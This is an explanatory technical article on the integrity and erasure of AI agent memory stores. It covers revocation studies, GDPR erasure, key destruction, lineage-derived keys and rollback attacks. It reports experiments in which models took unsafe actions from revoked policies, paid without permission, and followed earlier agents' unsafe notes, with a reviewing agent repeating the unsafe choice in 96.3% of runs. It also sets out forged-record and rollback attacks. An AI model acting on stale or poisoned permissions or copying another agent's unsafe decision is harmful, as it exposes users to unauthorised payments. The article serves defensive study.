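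Asking the assistant to forget something is even less reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of such requests, tests some systems that cannot remove anything they have stored. Others can remove only the notes a search returns, so they might delete the memory about 9920 but miss the profile.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep. After someone deleted or corrected a source, or a tool changed, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained usable. More than 92% of the agents' later actions relied on outdated information.

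### Revoked memories that search still returns

Some stores keep an outdated record and mark it as no longer valid, so that a company can later see what information its assistant had on a given date. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (*Revoked but Still Authoritative*, 2026) tested whether these marks have any effect. They counted a revocation as enforced if the store's ordinary search no longer returned the record.

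Researchers gave five systems an old policy that allowed something harmful and a newer one that forbade it. For example, one old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. A model then received the search results for an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. A full test had 810 trials, with ten attempts at each combination of nine scenarios and nine models.

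The researchers loaded the policies in two ways. They either wrote the old record in the system's own format, already marked as revoked where the format allowed it, or supplied ordinary text announcing the change and left the system to detect it.

| System | Old record loaded as revoked | Change announced in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Search returns it, ranked first | Marks it in 4 of 9 scenarios |
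| Zep | Its API doesn't allow this | Marks it in 6 of 9, but hides the mark from the application |
| Mem0, default settings | Search withholds it | Marks it in none |
| Mem0, set to return expired records | Search returns it, ranked first | Marks it in none |
| LangMem and cognee | The store no longer has it | Mark it in none |

In the first test, models took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with Mem0 set to return expired records. When the application filtered out revoked records before they reached the model, models took the unsafe action in none of 1,620 trials.

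Shen and colleagues conclude that no system enforces revocation in every case. That is accurate but a little harsh on Mem0, which by default withholds a record once it has an expiry date. However, Mem0 doesn't add the date when a user simply says that something has changed. The old policies may also have consistently ranked first partly because they tended to use more absolute language than their replacements.

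The results ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. Models took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when the system prompt had no rule against it and in 12.9% when it did. The two groups used different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the rule alone.

The models had little chance of choosing correctly, because applications usually pass them a record's text without its mark. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered the overall rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%. A filter on the chosen action lowered it to 18.1%, even though the researchers had given the filter the text of the revoked policies.

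The same could happen after the user tells the accounts assistant to ask before every payment to Halden. The old permission would still pass signature and origin checks, so the application also has to check whether that permission still applies.

Even a filter on revoked records can fail once an agent writes down what it did. A note such as "Paid Halden 320 without asking, as allowed" could lead later agents to act unsafely. In a further test on Graphiti, the researchers saved agents' unsafe decisions as ordinary records. With the filter on, the next agent acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs, and the third in 83.1%. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal intake instead, only 22 of 358 remained as active records, and agents acted unsafely in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs.

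A second agent that reads the same store is a poor safeguard. When one agent had chosen the unsafe action, a reviewing agent with its own question also chose it in 96.3% of runs.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that withholds a record if it is marked as revoked or if a newer record contradicts it. On Zep, where the application cannot see the marks, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. On one configuration of Mem0, it wrongly withheld 6 of 24 current records. Such a mistake could hide the user's newer instruction about Halden.

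### Erasing from a log that only grows

In a tamper-evident log, a missing record is treated as a sign of attack, so memories must be deleted another way. *MemLineage* uses a deletion marker, a new log entry that identifies the deleted memory and gives a reason. The original entry stays in the log and anyone can still prove that it was there, so an employee who had approved a fraudulent payment, for example, could not quietly remove the evidence.

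Data protection law, by contrast, can require erasure. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, including that the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, that the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on, or that it processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include data that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The accounts company might therefore have to keep its record of a payment for the tax authorities but erase the conversation around it.

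The GDPR protects people, not companies. Halden's account number is usually not personal data if Halden is a limited company, but it is if Halden is a sole trader. The user's own messages are likely to be personal data either way.

People have a separate right to have false records about them corrected. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepts that adding a later entry that cancels the false one can sometimes satisfy this right, even though the false entry stays visible. A deletion marker may therefore be enough to correct 9920, but it doesn't erase anything.

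### Destroying the key

The usual compromise is to encrypt each record with its own key before it enters the log, and to compute the chain of tags over the encrypted text:

*c*ᵢ = Enc(*k*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*, thread id, *i*, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

To erase record 1, the company destroys *k*₁. The encrypted text *c*₁ stays in place and the chain still verifies, but nobody can read the record. Copies in old backups become unreadable too, unless a backup also contains the key.

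The tags must be computed from the encrypted text, because anyone with the main key *k* could use a tag computed from the original to check guesses at the account number, as with a plain hash.

Alternatively, the company can keep the text in an ordinary database and put only a keyed hash of it in the log. It then erases the record by deleting the text and the key.

Both methods still reveal that a record existed, when the application saved it, and which thread it belonged to. Encrypted text also shows roughly how long the record was. If the thread ID contains a person's name, the name stays as well. A deletion marker can also reintroduce erased data if the reason recorded in it includes that data, as in "customer asked us to erase account 4471".

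The closest official guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form on 7 July 2026. Parts of them don't apply to a chain that a single organisation controls for itself, as the accounts company would. But the EDPB says its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that holds personal data, and a chained log raises the same difficulty.

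The board treats encrypted personal data and keyed hashes as personal data. Deleting the key makes encrypted data unintelligible, but only until someone breaks the encryption or finds a leaked copy of the key. If the blockchain is kept forever, the board expects even the best current encryption to fail eventually. Deleting the key to a keyed hash should prevent anyone from linking the hash to the original data. A hash without a key generally doesn't give enough protection on a public blockchain.

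The guidelines are not entirely consistent about what to store on a blockchain. In one passage, the board recommends that any personal data on the chain take the form of a proof of existence, such as a keyed hash, with the data itself kept elsewhere. In a later passage, it advises against putting personal data on a chain even in hashed or encrypted form, because erasing it is so difficult. The board is most positive about perfectly hiding commitments, which are values that fix a message in advance without revealing anything about it. A commitment becomes useless once the company deletes the message and the random number used to make the commitment.

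Any data left after an erasure request must be effectively anonymous, whatever method a company uses, and the company isn't excused if its technology makes deletion impossible. During the public consultation, some respondents asked the EDPB to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. The EDPB (2026) declined and listed these requests among misreadings of the guidelines. European regulators therefore accept key destruction as a useful measure, but not as automatic proof of erasure.

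### Keys that follow the derivation

If each record has its own key, the supplier profile will still be readable after the company destroys the key to the PDF.

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write memories from the conversations. They deleted the original messages and searched the store as an attacker would, with access to every file and all current keys. They recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion and 67 when each record had its own key, because the model had copied the secrets into its summaries.

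Their system, LinEra, computes each memory's key from the keys of the memories it came from:

*k*(profile) = KDF(*k*(PDF), *k*(permission), *s*)

KDF is a function that mixes several keys into a new one, and *s* is a secret value for the profile itself. Once the company destroys the PDF's key, it can no longer compute the profile's key, so all copies of the profile become unreadable without anyone having to find them. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

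This guarantee depends on complete derivation links. LinEra therefore counts everything in the model's context as a source, as the simplest mode of *MemLineage* does, and so erases many harmless memories as well. If a memory has *f* source messages and the company forgets a random share *p* of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)ᶠ

When the company forgets 1% of messages, a memory with 4 sources has a 96% chance of surviving, and one with 100 sources has a 37% chance. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the memories that the model had written from whole sessions and earlier summaries. It erased 3.8% when the model wrote from only four messages at a time.

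Rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages repaired most of the damage. For memories based on whole sessions, a standard score for answer quality fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 after deletion and rose to 27.9 after rewriting.

LinEra can't erase a fact that another source repeats. If the user had also typed 9920 into the chat, destroying the PDF's key would not affect that message. LinEra also can't erase copies that left the system earlier, such as text the application sent to a model provider.

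### Going back or removing only what is affected

If the company mainly wants to stop paying 9920, it can restore the last checkpoint from before the PDF arrived. The checkpoint's tags show that nobody has altered it since, but it could still contain false memories. If an earlier email had already mentioned 9920, the restored version would contain it too.

Restoring an earlier copy also undoes every genuine change made since that copy was saved. If the user had since withdrawn the assistant's permission to pay without asking, the restored thread would contain that permission again. The company should therefore keep a separate list of revocations and erasures, and reapply those made after the copy was saved before the assistant resumes work.

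The alternative is to follow the derivation links from the PDF and remove only what came from it. Zhao and colleagues propose a system that first withdraws every affected memory, so the agent can't use them during the repair. It then tries to rebuild them from sources that are still valid, and restores only those that pass a check. The Halden profile could come back as "account 4471, limit 500", based on the user's original messages.

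Rebuilding takes time and computing power, so the system chooses the memories that maximise

Σ (*w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the value of memory *i*, *c*ᵢ is the amount of resources needed to rebuild it, and λ sets how much those resources matter. The variable *x*ᵢ is 1 if the system rebuilds the memory and 0 if it doesn't. The system can rebuild a memory only if it also rebuilds any others that the memory depends on.

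After corrections in a tool-use benchmark, the system restored 45.1% of memories when it attempted only those it considered repairable, compared with 48.8% when it attempted all of them. Being selective reduced the resources needed by 43%. After deletions in a second benchmark, the system restored only 5.1%, because most of the affected memories depended on the deleted source. The main advantage of this approach is that it leaves unrelated memories unchanged.

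No outdated memory stayed in use in these tests, but the researchers had given the system complete derivation links, some of which a real store may lack.

| Method | What the company loses | How 9920 could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a checkpoint | Every later memory and correction | It entered before the checkpoint |
| Withdraw everything derived from the PDF | The profile and payment note, including their true parts | A copy has no recorded link |
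| Withdraw and rebuild | Only what the system can't rebuild | A copy has no recorded link |

*Agent Preference Memory Integrity Verification System* (2026), an anonymous technical disclosure, describes a system that uses signed checkpoints and removes entries that it can't verify or that look anomalous. The system can then rebuild preferences from a log of interactions. The memory about 9920 has a valid signature, so the system would have to detect that it contradicts older memories, but a real change of bank would contradict them too.

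### Telling a restore from a rollback attack

If the company copies an old version of the thread back into the database, anyone who checks it against the separately stored head can detect the rollback, but can't tell from the head whether an administrator or an attacker made it.

The company can avoid this by never lowering the number of records in the head. Suppose the log has 12 records and the false number arrived in record 9. To return to record 8, an administrator adds a new event:

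`{"event": "restore", "position": 13, "target": 8, "target_tag": "t8", "reason": "forged bank details", "approved_by": "finance-lead"}`

Record 13 logs a rollback to record 8 and becomes the new head of the log. The assistant then works from the thread as it stood at record 8, while records 9 to 12 stay in the log for investigators. If an attacker instead restores an old copy of the database, the log has no rollback event and its record count is too low.

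An attacker who controls the application could try to write a restore event, so the approval needs a signature made with a key that the application doesn't hold. The signature should cover the thread id, the position and the target, so that nobody can reuse an old approval.

After a disk failure, the company may have only the old backup. If the head is still at 12 and the backup ends at record 8, the company knows that four records are missing, but not what they contained. The restore event can still take position 13, but it should list records 9 to 12 as lost. One of those records might have been a withdrawal of the permission to pay Halden, so the assistant should ask the user to confirm the permission before making another payment.
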